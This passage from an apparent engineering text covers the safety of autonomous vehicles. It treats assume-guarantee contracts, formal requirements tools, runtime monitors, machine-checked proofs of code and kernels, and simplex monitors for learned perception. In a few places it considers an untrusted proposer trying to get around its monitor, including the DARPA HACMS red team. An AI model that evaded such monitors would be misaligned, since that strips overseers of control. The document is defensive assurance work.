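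A new part can safely replace an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, which engineers call refinement. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the usual condition that contract (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁, with each guarantee written in its "A implies G" form. For example, a thruster that brakes at 0.025 m/s² between −20 and 50 °C can replace one that brakes at 0.02 m/s² between 0 and 40 °C. A thruster that brakes at 0.03 m/s² but works only above 10 °C cannot replace the same part, even though it brakes harder, because the original works down to 0 °C.

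Composition gives the contract of several connected parts. For two components, with the guarantees again in "A implies G" form, it is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (everything outside G).

The combined system must assume that if both parts keep their contracts, both parts' assumptions hold. One part's guarantee can discharge the other's assumption, so the system no longer has to assume it about the outside world. If the monitor assumes a position error of at most 0.5 m, a sensor that guarantees an error of at most 0.4 m discharges the assumption, but one that guarantees only 0.6 m does not.

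When components feed each other, a proof is circular if it uses each one's guarantee to justify the other's assumption. Backes and colleagues describe two components, each taking the other's output as its input, that both assume a positive input and guarantee a positive output. These contracts don't ensure that the signals are positive. If both components send −1, neither has broken its contract, because neither received the input it assumed. A spacecraft would have the same loop if its position filter assumed that the thrusters had obeyed their commands, and its thruster controller assumed that the position estimate was right.

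The remedy is to base each part of the argument on something already established. AGREE, the contract-checking tool that Backes and colleagues used, puts the components in a fixed order. To discharge an assumption at the current step, it may use the current guarantees of components earlier in the order and any component's guarantees from previous steps. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) instead delays the signal by one step wherever two components form a loop.

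Phan and colleagues also found that contracts can force two recovery functions to act together. In their example, a rover must never run out of power. When its battery runs low, the mission planner's recovery function sends it back to the last power station. The planner assumes that the trip back will use no more energy than the trip out, but only the navigation system's simple controller guarantees this. The advanced navigation controller might take a longer route and drain the battery, so navigation must switch to its simple controller whenever the planner switches to its recovery function.

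### The contracts around the keep-out mechanism

Suppose the designers divide the spacecraft's 1.5 s reaction time into 1.0 s between checks, 0.1 s for the age of the sensor reading, 0.1 s for computing and 0.3 s for the thrusters to respond. The spacecraft has a mass of 500 kg. Its authority mechanism then needs contracts at five boundaries:

| Boundary | Who makes the promise | Assumption | Guarantee |
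|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors to monitor | Sensors | The station is in view and within range | Position is within 0.5 m of the truth and at most 0.1 s old |
| Proposer to mechanism | Authority mechanism | Nothing about the proposer | Only a well-formed, punctual, unexpired and approved proposal reaches the thrusters |
| Mechanism to actuators | Thrusters | Commands are in the agreed format and range | Braking starts within 0.3 s, and no other source can command the thrusters |
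| Computing platform to mechanism | Computer and operating system | The mechanism stays within its declared memory and needs at most 0.1 s per check | No other program can alter its memory, and it gets 0.1 s of processor time every 1.0 s |
| Vehicle to recovery function | Vehicle | Mass is at most 500 kg and enough propellant remains | Braking is at least 0.02 m/s², and acceleration towards the boundary is at most 0.05 m/s² |

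The sensor contract must limit the age of readings because an old reading delays intervention as much as a slow reaction does. If readings were a second older than promised, the monitor would have to intervene at 5.92 m instead of 4.52 m. Writing the contract also shows that the original calculation treated the speed reading as exact. If the speed could be wrong by 0.01 m/s, the monitor would need another 0.2 m.

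The proposer's contract is unusual because the authority mechanism cannot rely on anything the proposer's developers promise, even that the proposer will send a valid command every second. The mechanism must refuse malformed, late and expired messages as well as unsafe ones. Expiry matters most when the monitor approves whole plans in advance. A single command that arrives late but passes a new check on arrival is still safe, though it may waste fuel.

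The limit of 0.05 m/s² also has to come from outside the planner, either from the size of the thrusters or from an assured limiter between the planner and the thrusters.

In airliners, the platform contract is often based on ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems on computers that run several aircraft functions at once. The Boeing 787 and Airbus A380 both have shared computers of this general kind. The operating system gives each function a partition, which is its own area of memory and its own slots in a fixed, repeating timetable. If the planner goes into an endless loop, its slot ends on time and the authority mechanism still runs. So the planner can share a computer with the authority mechanism without meeting the same assurance level, although the operating system that separates them must meet it. Separation in time is harder on processors with several cores, because a program on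 one core can slow programs on the others by using the memory they share. DO-297, guidance that RTCA published in 2005, divides the work of approving a shared computer among the platform's supplier, the suppliers of the programs and the company that puts them together.

The vehicle's contract is the easiest to break without changing any software. A 500 kg spacecraft needs 10 N of thrust to brake at 0.02 m/s². With 100 kg of added cargo, the same thrust brakes it at only 0.017 m/s², and the monitor must intervene at 4.94 m, even though the planner can no longer accelerate the spacecraft as hard. An aircraft recovery function that climbs also depends on weight, air density and ice on the wings.

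Barron Associates proposed contracts like these for every level of an unmanned aircraft's control system and used them as the run-time monitors' checks. For example, the actuators assume valid inputs and guarantee to follow commands. Flight management assumes that the levels below it are working and guarantees to keep the aircraft clear of obstacles. For mission planning, the highest level, the company's poster lists both the assumption and the guarantee as "TBD".

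### From an English sentence to a formula

Engineers usually write requirements in English, which tools cannot check. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) has them write in a restricted form of English instead, called FRETISH, which it translates into logic automatically. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, give an example from ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous drones. In flight, the drone must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from any intruding aircraft. In FRETISH, this becomes

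`in flight_mode aircraft shall always satisfy (horizontal_intruder_distance > 250 | vertical_intruder_distance > 50)`

where the upright bar means "or". In simplified form, the resulting formula is

H(flight_mode → (horizontal_intruder_distance > 250 ∨ vertical_intruder_distance > 50)),

where H means "at every moment so far". A computer can evaluate this from data it already has, with no need to predict the future.

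The formula also differs slightly from the English. A drone exactly 250 feet away satisfies "at least 250 feet" but not "> 250". The difference is harmless here because the formula is stricter, but it arose in translating the English into FRETISH, which a person still does by hand. That step can also add many requirements. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) formalised 14 English requirements for a jet engine controller and ended up with 42, after talking to the manufacturer's experts and studying its test cases.

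In FRETISH, a "when" condition normally takes effect only at the moment it becomes true. For the spacecraft approaching at 0.30 m/s, an engineer might write "when distance <= 4.52 the authority_mechanism shall immediately satisfy source = recovery". A mechanism that braked for one step and then handed control back to the planner would meet that requirement. The engineer should instead write "the authority_mechanism shall always satisfy if distance <= 4.52 then source = recovery". Pressburger, Katis and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft* when they tried to say that an aircraft must stay in its current mode until it has a reason to leave.

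Other NASA tools can turn the formula into a monitor that runs on the vehicle. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues did this in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors* for a rule that an aircraft flying slower than 100 m/s must regain that speed within 10 seconds. When they stalled an aircraft in a flight simulator, the monitor reported a violation after the 10 seconds had passed. The user has to write separate code to respond to the report. An authority mechanism needs to act before anything goes wrong, so its designers should generate the monitor from the rule for intervening rather than the rule about the keep-out zone.

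### What the tools then verify

Once the requirements are formulas, a tool can check whether they are realizable, meaning that some system could meet them all whatever inputs it receives. FRET runs this check with model checkers such as Kind 2 and JKind, which either prove a property or produce a sequence of events that violates it.

Pressburger and colleagues used this check on an electric aircraft that takes off on rotors and cruises on its wings. Their first requirements allowed it to jump from wing-borne flight to hovering on its rotors, because nobody had written that it must otherwise stay in its current mode. The check also showed that their time limit made the requirements unrealizable. They wanted the aircraft to slow from 120 knots and start hovering within 10 time steps, losing at most 10 knots per step, but it needs 10 steps to slow to 20 knots and another to change mode. The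 requirements were realizable with a limit of 11 steps.

AGREE makes the same kind of check and also tests whether the contracts of the parts together imply the contract of the whole. Backes and colleagues applied it to a NASA flight control system with four computers that cross-check each other. On a laptop, JKind proved the top-level contract from those of the four computers in 7 seconds, and the contract of each computer from those of its parts in 115 seconds. Realizability analysis found a contradiction that both the engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalised them had missed. One requirement set a command to zero after an actuator failure, another set its multiplier to one after a data-link failure, and nobody had considered both failures happening at once.

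These proofs cover less than the original English requirements did. For example, NASA required that the aircraft remain easy enough to fly after two failures, as judged on a scale that test pilots use. No formula can express that, so the team instead proved that the average command to each actuator stays within limits however many computers fail. Another component's design did not match its requirements, and the experts decided that the design was right and changed the requirement.

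For the inspection spacecraft, AGREE could confirm that a sensor error of 0.4 m satisfies a monitor that tolerates 0.5 m, and produce a counterexample if a new supplier's sensor had an error of 0.6 m. It could not show that the sensor achieves 0.4 m. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) explains that AGREE assumes that the lowest-level contracts are true, and engineers must verify those by other means. The stopping distance is also difficult to analyse because it depends on the square of the speed, and Pressburger and colleagues describe FRET's analysis as handling linear arithmetic. Engineers would have to replace the curve with straight-line limits or prove that part separately. They would also have to prove that the monitor's code meets its contract.

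### Checking assumptions during flight

A proof made on the ground is valid in flight only while its assumptions hold, so the vehicle should check them as it flies. Time stamps reveal old sensor readings, and a second sensor of a different type can reveal large errors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor can detect a broken assumption only if it has access to the relevant data. A program that has lost its processor time cannot report the loss, so the platform needs a separate hardware timer that raises an alarm when the program stops responding.

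Available thrust is harder to check because nobody can observe it until the thrusters fire. The spacecraft could make a short test burn while still far from the station. If the burn shows that it can brake at only 0.01 m/s², the monitor can move its intervention distance out to 8.04 m. If the weakness first appears when the recovery function takes over at 4.52 m, it may be too late to stop. Even a successful test burn doesn't guarantee that the thrusters will work later.

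The broadest assumption is that a function is being used within its operational domain, the stated conditions in which it is approved to work. For the spacecraft, the domain might include the range of distances, speeds and sun angles at which it may approach the station. The contracts guarantee nothing outside that domain, so the vehicle needs to detect when it is leaving and have a safe response that still works outside it.

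EASA distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the design domain of a learned component. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that the component's domain needs finer detail because developers also use it to choose training data and check that the data are representative. EASA wants developers to trace the parameters of the component's domain back to those of the system's domain. Contracts elsewhere require the same matching of assumptions. If the spacecraft may approach in any light but its camera network was trained only on images with the sun behind the camera, the developers must either collect more images or restrict the approach.

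Experts usually write these domains by hand, as ranges for each parameter. Simple ranges can include combinations that are impossible or dangerous, such as a normal landing speed in the wrong weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a score function αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away. The combined score of a new condition x is

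α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x)),

so it is high near any recorded condition and higher still where there are many. A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a set threshold.

The method was tested on two experimental collision-avoidance systems whose true domains were known, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test conditions it accepted were inside the domain. But it recognised only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, at a threshold meant to exclude no more than 10% of conditions like those recorded. The recordings did not cover large parts of the true domain. A monitor built this way would rarely accept a condition outside the domain, but it would often reject valid conditions unlike those recorded.

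The method also cannot determine whether a recorded condition is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe recorded conditions stay inside the domain unless someone labels them. They recommend using the result as one piece of evidence alongside expert judgement.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Software that has worked for years still depends on the operational domain it worked in, even if nobody wrote that domain down. On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a single number in the part of the navigation software reused from Ariane 4.

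The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch crew could quickly restart the countdown after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the developers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit.

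The developers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal velocity, this was true of Ariane 4. In contract terms, the software assumed Ariane 4's velocity range and guaranteed correct navigation data in return, but nobody checked whether Ariane 5 met the assumption. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification. The Board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software. It also argued that a mandatory "declaration of limitation" for the equipment would have exposed the mismatch.

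Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, went further and argued that the developers should have written the limit into the code as a condition on its input. They thought this would probably have prevented the accident, because any competent team would have checked that every use of the code met the condition. Meyer had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since his company sold a programming language with such conditions built in. A written limit would have helped only if someone had compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory, which was missing from the specification. A tool that checks composition would have reported the limit as an assumption that no other part of the rocket guaranteed.

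The rocket carried a second inertial reference system as a backup, with identical hardware and software. The backup failed first, for the same reason, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated anything it received as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart. The Board blamed a culture that planned only for random hardware faults. An identical spare is a sensible defence against those faults, but not against a false assumption that both units share. The inspection spacecraft would be just as exposed if its planner, monitor and recovery function all relied on two copies of the same position sensor, and both copies misread the station under the same lighting.

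## Proving the authority mechanism correct, from algorithm to machine code

The inspection spacecraft's contracts specify what its authority mechanism must do. Its developers must then show that the machine code on board does it, and testing cannot show this even for a small monitor. One that reads a distance and a speed, each stored in 32 bits, has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take 585,000 years.

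A formal proof covers every input. Engineers describe the program and the property they want in a mathematically precise notation, and a computer checks the argument that the property always holds. In theorem proving, a person usually guides the argument and the machine checks each step. A model checker, such as those that FRET uses, examines every state that a model of the program can reach, looking for one that violates the property. Abstract interpretation runs the program on ranges of values, such as "any speed from 0 to 0.4 m/s", to show that no run can overflow or divide by zero. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues accept a method as formal analysis only if it is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it may be false. A sound tool may still raise false alarms or fail to reach a conclusion.

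### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

Civil aviation has had rules for using formal proofs about software since RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333. Developers may use proof in place of many reviews and some tests. Proof suits requirements that something always or never happens, which a finite set of tests generally cannot verify. Developers must still test the finished machine code. Most proofs are about source code, so developers must also show that the proved property still holds after compilation.

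Structural coverage does not apply to a proof, because a proof does not run the code, so DO-333 needs other ways to find missing requirements and code that serves no purpose. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes four tasks. Developers must prove each requirement completely and justify every assumption in the proof. They must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output. They must check that no output depends on data it should not depend on. Finally, they must review the code for anything that serves no purpose, because no practical tool can find all of it.

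The check on input conditions would catch a gap in the spacecraft's monitor. Suppose one requirement selects the recovery function when the distance is at most 4.52 m, and another selects the planner when it is more than 4.52 m. The distance could also be "not a number", a value that computers produce for operations such as dividing zero by zero. This value is neither at most 4.52 nor more than 4.52, so the requirements don't specify which one the monitor should select when the distance reading is meaningless.

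Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proofs for parts of the critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350. Engineers write a contract for each C function, and a tool tries to prove that the code complies. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than unit testing, partly because the tool can repeat the proofs after a change. Dassault Aviation tried proof on flight control software in units of about 50,000 lines, to show that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred internal conditions, most of them simple limits on values. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the conditions, and theorem provers handled the rest. The setup took about a person-month, and the method then saved about a person-month per release. These are the companies' own figures, and one co-author of the article reporting them works for a company that sells proof tools.

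A proof that replaces a test is only as trustworthy as the tool that checked it. DO-330 is aviation's separate guidance for approving tools, but NASA found that formal methods tools had rarely gone through the process. Between 2014 and 2016, NASA paid for simulated approvals of Java PathFinder, CodeHawk and the Kind 2 model checker. For NASA's earlier *DO-333 Case Studies*, Boeing and Rockwell Collins applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system to show applicants and regulators what the evidence would look like.

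### The geometric rule

The top layer is the rule, which in US regulations requires pilots to see other aircraft and pass "well clear" of them. A drone's software needs a numerical definition of "well clear". NASA provides one in DAIDALUS, a library that warns a remote pilot of conflicts and shows which manoeuvres would avoid them.

Let s be the horizontal position of the drone relative to the other aircraft, v its relative velocity and D a distance of 4,000 feet. With the default settings in Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, the two aircraft violate the rule if their altitudes differ by no more than 450 feet and either

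‖s‖ ≤ D, or 0 ≤ τ ≤ 35 s and d ≤ D.

Here d is how close they will come horizontally if neither turns or changes speed, and τ is an estimate of the time left:

τ = (D² − ‖s‖²)/(s · v) if they are converging, and −1 otherwise.

If two aircraft fly head-on at the same altitude and close at 500 feet per second (about 300 knots), τ is 38.4 s when they are 20,000 feet apart, and they are still well clear. The violation begins when they are about 18,370 feet apart.

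NASA's mathematicians wrote this rule and the algorithms around it in PVS, a theorem prover from SRI International. They proved, for example, that two aircraft flying straight at constant speed violate the rule during at most one stretch of time. Without this property, an alert could stop and restart even though neither aircraft had manoeuvred. According to NASA, such properties helped an expert panel discard two of three proposed definitions of "well clear" before anyone had to implement the requirement.

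Another theorem is that DAIDALUS marks a turn as a conflict exactly when the turn would bring the drone too close to another aircraft within the lookahead time. The theorem assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying straight, which it may not do.

PolyCARP, a related NASA library, handles polygons, such as the boundary of a drone's permitted area. Its algorithms decide whether a position lies inside a polygon and whether a straight flight path will cross the polygon's edge. NASA verified these algorithms in PVS too.

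The DAIDALUS proofs are about mathematical models, but the software people use is written in Java and C++. Muñoz and colleagues compared the two by running both on 95 difficult encounters, averaging 180 time steps each, and sampling 400 random points in each range of manoeuvres. They counted a range as different if more than 1% of its points disagreed. By that measure, the two disagreed on under 0.1% of the steps. This is good evidence for a library that advises a pilot, but it is not proof.

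### Rounding error

Such disagreements arise partly because PVS reasons about exact numbers, while computers round. A tiny rounding error matters when it changes which branch a program takes. To compute τ, the program checks whether s · v is negative. If the true value is just below zero but the computed value is zero, the program treats the aircraft as not converging and returns −1.

Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues, in *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, dealt with this using PRECiSA, a tool that generates C code from a PVS model and calculates a limit ε on the rounding error. The generated code treats s · v as negative only if it is below −ε, and as non-negative only if it is at least ε. Otherwise it returns a warning. For an illustrative case with all inputs between 1 and 2, ε is 3.55 × 10⁻¹⁵, and PRECiSA also produces a proof of that limit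 for PVS to check. Some warnings are false alarms, but the code always returns one when rounding could change the branch. An authority mechanism could treat each warning as a refusal, though it would occasionally refuse an action it should have allowed.

PRECiSA could not handle the complete rule, even though it fits on a page or two. The team had to split it into six cases, according to whether the relative motion was upward, downward or level and whether there was any horizontal motion, and then prove in PVS that the six together matched the original. They wrote by hand the C function that chooses between the cases, and guided some of the proofs themselves.

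### Generating the monitor's code

NASA also uses Copilot, a language for writing monitors. An engineer describes how values change over time, and Copilot generates C code that runs once per time step. A simple example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on when the average is below 18 °C and off when it is above 21 °C.

In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) built CopilotVerifier to prove that the C code Copilot generates behaves like the Copilot description. The tool checks each monitor after Copilot has generated it, which takes far less work than proving the code generator correct for every possible monitor.

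The proof is a bisimulation, which shows that two programs remain in matching states as they run. CopilotVerifier first shows that the description and the C code start in matching states. It then shows that, from any pair of matching states, one time step leads to another matching pair, with both programs calling the same outside functions with the same values. By induction, the programs match at every step. For the thermostat, this requires 5 small proofs about the starting state and 44 about the step, 30 of which confirm that the C code never indexes outside its five-element array. An automatic solver handles all the proofs.

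Scott and colleagues ran CopilotVerifier on Copilot's own test examples and report finding eight bugs in Copilot. Some of the generated C code read memory outside its arrays, some would not compile, and a function that should give the sign of a number returned 1 for zero. Copilot's developers have fixed all eight bugs. The team thinks Copilot's existing random tests would probably have missed some of the memory errors. The project took just under a year. CopilotVerifier has 1,854 lines of code, and the team added another 871 to an existing library.

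It also proved a Copilot version of the well-clear rule. The main step took less than a second because, by default, CopilotVerifier checks that both programs do the same floating-point operations in the same order, without computing their results. This check would not detect a harmful rounding error, so a team would still need an analysis like that of Ferreira and colleagues.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The safety argument combined the proof with random tests and measurements of running time and memory use. The proof does not cover the outside function that the monitor calls to respond to a problem. CopilotVerifier assumes that this function does not change the monitor's memory. In an authority mechanism, the outside function would hand control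 to the recovery function, so developers would have to verify the outside function separately.

RTLola, a monitoring language from Germany's CISPA research centre, works in a similar way. Before generating code, its tools reject circular definitions and calculate how many past values the monitor must store, which fixes its memory use in advance. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues used it in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* to check the positions that other aircraft broadcast by radio against a drone's own sensor. Their version generates Rust code with comments that link each part to the specification, so that a reviewer can trace it.

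Two mistakes in their printed example show why a traceable program still needs more checking. The specification defines a bearing error as arctan(370.4/(r − 370.4)), where r is the distance in metres, but the Rust code beside it calculates 370.4/r − arctan(370.4). At 10 km, the first gives 0.038 and the second −1.53. An attempt to prove that the code matches the specification would fail and expose this mistake. The other mistake is in the specification itself. The requirement is that the bearing error must not exceed 0.8 degrees at long range, but the printed rule raises the alarm when the error is within that limit. Code that matched this rule would pass the proof but do the opposite of what the engineers wanted. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, describe another RTLola code generator that adds the annotations needed to prove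 that the code matches the specification.

### The compiler and the operating system

CopilotVerifier relies on an ordinary compiler, Clang, to translate C correctly, but compilers make mistakes. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah fed randomly generated C programs to a range of compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert. Xavier Leroy and colleagues had used the Coq theorem prover to prove that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program specifies. The Utah team found errors in the parts of CompCert outside the proof, but found no wrong translations in the proved parts after years of computing time. Copilot's developers have experimented with CompCert, which at the time did not support many of their users' processors but has since added support for more.

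If the authority mechanism shares a computer with the proposer, its safety depends on the operating system that separates them. The best-known proof of such software is for seL4, a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the main proof in 2009. It shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, and later proofs show that a program cannot change memory it has no permission to change. Scott and colleagues point out that seL4's translation from C to machine code also has an after-the-fact check like theirs.

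| seL4 in 2009 | Approximate size or effort |
|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving this kernel | 11 person-years |
| Tools and methods for the proof | 9 person-years |

Klein's team had found 16 defects in the C code by testing, and the proof exposed another 144. They expected a second kernel of this kind to need only about 6 person-years of proof. Even so, the table shows why the authority mechanism has to be small. The proof took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, so even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code, proving a million-line planner correct would take about 1,260 person-years. Weaker properties take much less effort to prove, as Dassault's 50,000-line units show, but ruling out overflows in a planner does not make its plans safe.

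The US defence research agency DARPA tested this isolation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers installed seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and confined the camera software to its own Linux partition. DARPA then gave a red team, hired to attack the system, full control of that partition. The attackers could not break out of it or disturb the helicopter's flight software. A proposer that is actively trying to get around the authority mechanism is close to the worst case for it. A failed attack proves less than a theorem does, since other attackers might have succeeded. But the test also covered the hardware and the system's configuration, which the theorem assumes are correct.

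The main seL4 proof does not cover timing. The spacecraft's monitor needs 0.1 s of processor time every second, and its developers would have to show by a separate analysis that it gets this time.

### Proofs written by AI

Most of the cost of seL4 was skilled labour, which AI systems can increasingly supply. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues measured this in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), which has 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, the model must write a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus rely on automatic solvers for much of the reasoning, whereas a Lean proof usually must spell out more steps. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

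The benchmark consists mostly of short, separate programs, but models have since managed larger ones. In early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Anthropic's model Claude write a version of the zlib compression library in Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original.

AI is therefore letting teams prove larger programs correct. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the proof checker applies the same rules to a model's proof as to a person's. A person still has to read the theorem, since a model that writes its own specification can prove something true but useless. For an authority mechanism, the most likely gain is that proving a somewhat larger monitor, and repairing the proof when the code changes, will take less work. The gain for the proposer is smaller, because nobody has written down a theorem for a job like choosing a sensible place to land.

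### What a proof leaves open

The main objection to relying on these proofs is that they depend on a model of the machine and a written specification, either of which can be wrong. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there, but in space, radiation can flip a bit. If the monitor stores its 4.52 m threshold as an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, flipping one bit can turn it into 2.26 m, which may leave too little distance to stop. Engineers protect against this with error-correcting memory or with several processors that compare results.

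Wrong requirements are probably a greater danger than code that fails to implement them. Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in software in service tend to lie in the requirements, not the code, and that in the two decades after the previous edition of DO-178 appeared in 1992, nobody attributed a death to airliner software that failed to implement its requirements. If so, proving that code meets its requirements addresses a problem that ordinary methods already handled well in conventional aircraft, though at great expense. Proof can also help with the requirements, as it did for the well-clear rule, but only after someone has thought of a property to check. DO-333 also calls for a review or analysis of whether each formal statement faithfully represents the English one, and the engineers could have caught RTLola's inverted alarm at that step.

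A program's correctness also depends on tools and code outside the proof. Kiran Gopinathan tested the Lean version of zlib with huge numbers of random inputs and found no memory errors in the proved code. He did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and a way to crash the program through an unverified file reader. CopilotVerifier likewise depends on its models of Copilot and of compiled C. Its developers have no robust way to test the Copilot model beyond careful engineering and comparison with another implementation.

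Testing reaches these places because it runs the real code on the real computer. It can reveal errors that the proof's authors didn't think to look for, such as a wrong model of the processor, a misconfigured partition or a sensor that reports in feet. But it reveals them only in the cases that somebody tests. Proof and testing therefore cover different mistakes, and how much confidence they justify together is a question of probability. For the inspection spacecraft, the developers would still have to fire the thrusters on a test stand to confirm that braking starts within 0.3 s of the command.

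## Limits of the method: untrusted sensors, missing safe states and wrongful refusals

The inspection spacecraft is an easy case. Its safety rule concerns one large object whose distance ordinary instruments can measure, and the spacecraft can retreat by braking. Its monitor can be cautious, because a needless stop wastes only some time and propellant. Many vehicles lack at least one of these advantages. For them, the proofs are still valid but cover less of what can go wrong.

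### When only the learned software can see the danger

A monitor that keeps a car clear of obstacles needs to have their positions. If it gets them from the proposer's own neural network, any obstacle the network misses will be absent from both the plan and the check, and the monitor will let the car hit it. One remedy is a second, simpler detector that measures only what the safety rule requires.

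Bansal, Kim and colleagues designed one for self-driving cars in *Perception Simplex* (2022). They looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the car's software failed to detect, respectively, a truck, a white semi-trailer and a roadside crash cushion. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and eventually ignored the person. In all four, the software failed to register that something was there. To avoid hitting an object, a car only needs to know which parts of the road ahead are occupied. It doesn't need to identify objects or tell them apart, and it needs to know their height only if it could pass underneath.

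That is simple enough for an algorithm without any learning. Bansal and colleagues used an existing one called Depth Clustering, which groups the points that a lidar (a laser scanner) measures according to their geometry. They showed that, under stated constraints, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. If this detector finds something in the car's path that the neural network missed, the car brakes to a stop.

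The formula also gives a speed limit. Suppose a is 0.02 and b is 0.1 m. The detector is certain to find a one-metre obstacle from 45 m away, but a half-metre obstacle only from 20 m. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 45 m if it is travelling at up to about 68 km/h, and within 20 m at up to about 43 km/h. Its makers must therefore decide the smallest obstacle it has to avoid and limit its speed to match.

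The guarantee holds only for obstacles that are standing still or moving away, and only if the lidar works. The detector does not account for lanes, so the car may stop for an obstacle that it would have passed safely.

*Synergistic Simplex*, a later paper from the same group, addresses the needless stops by letting the monitor use the neural network's lane detection. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally keep unverified outputs like this out of a monitor, but the paper allows them if faults can spread only in certain ways. Designers draw each function as a point and add an arrow from one function to another if a fault in the first could cause a fault in the second. The arrows must not form a loop, and they must all eventually lead to a single final function,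 such as the planner.

The monitor may then use a learned output only if no chain of arrows, in either direction, connects that output to the function the monitor is checking. Lane detection qualifies, but a step that prepares images for the obstacle detector does not, because one fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and give the monitor wrong information at the same time. The paper also excludes anything that depends on the obstacle detector, because using it in the monitor would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

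The lane detection must also be correct. The paper compares this with the usual assumption that the brakes work, since a car that misjudges its lane is in danger whatever the monitor does. The comparison is only partly convincing, because if the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the original monitor would still brake for the obstacle, while the new one might dismiss it as being in another lane. The paper acknowledges this risk and shows that the new monitor is never worse than having no monitor. It also treats two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, which is a weaker condition than the absence of shared causes of failure that aviation requires. In the experiments, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so glare or snow might spoil both.

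In a small simulation, giving the monitor lane information let the car finish its route much more often. The researchers put an obstacle in the neighbouring lane and made the network fail to detect it. With the original monitor, the car finished only one run out of ten because it kept making emergency stops. With lane information, it finished seven and never hit anything. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without a monitor and stopped every time with either monitor. The obstacles did not move and the weather was clear, so these runs cannot show how often the method would fail on a real road.

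When the monitor rejects an action, it can also send the planner the position of the missed obstacle and allow another attempt before braking. The planner still doesn't have to be trusted, because the monitor checks the new proposal as strictly as the old one. With this feedback, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs in a separate simulator.

### Monitors for a camera that looks for a runway

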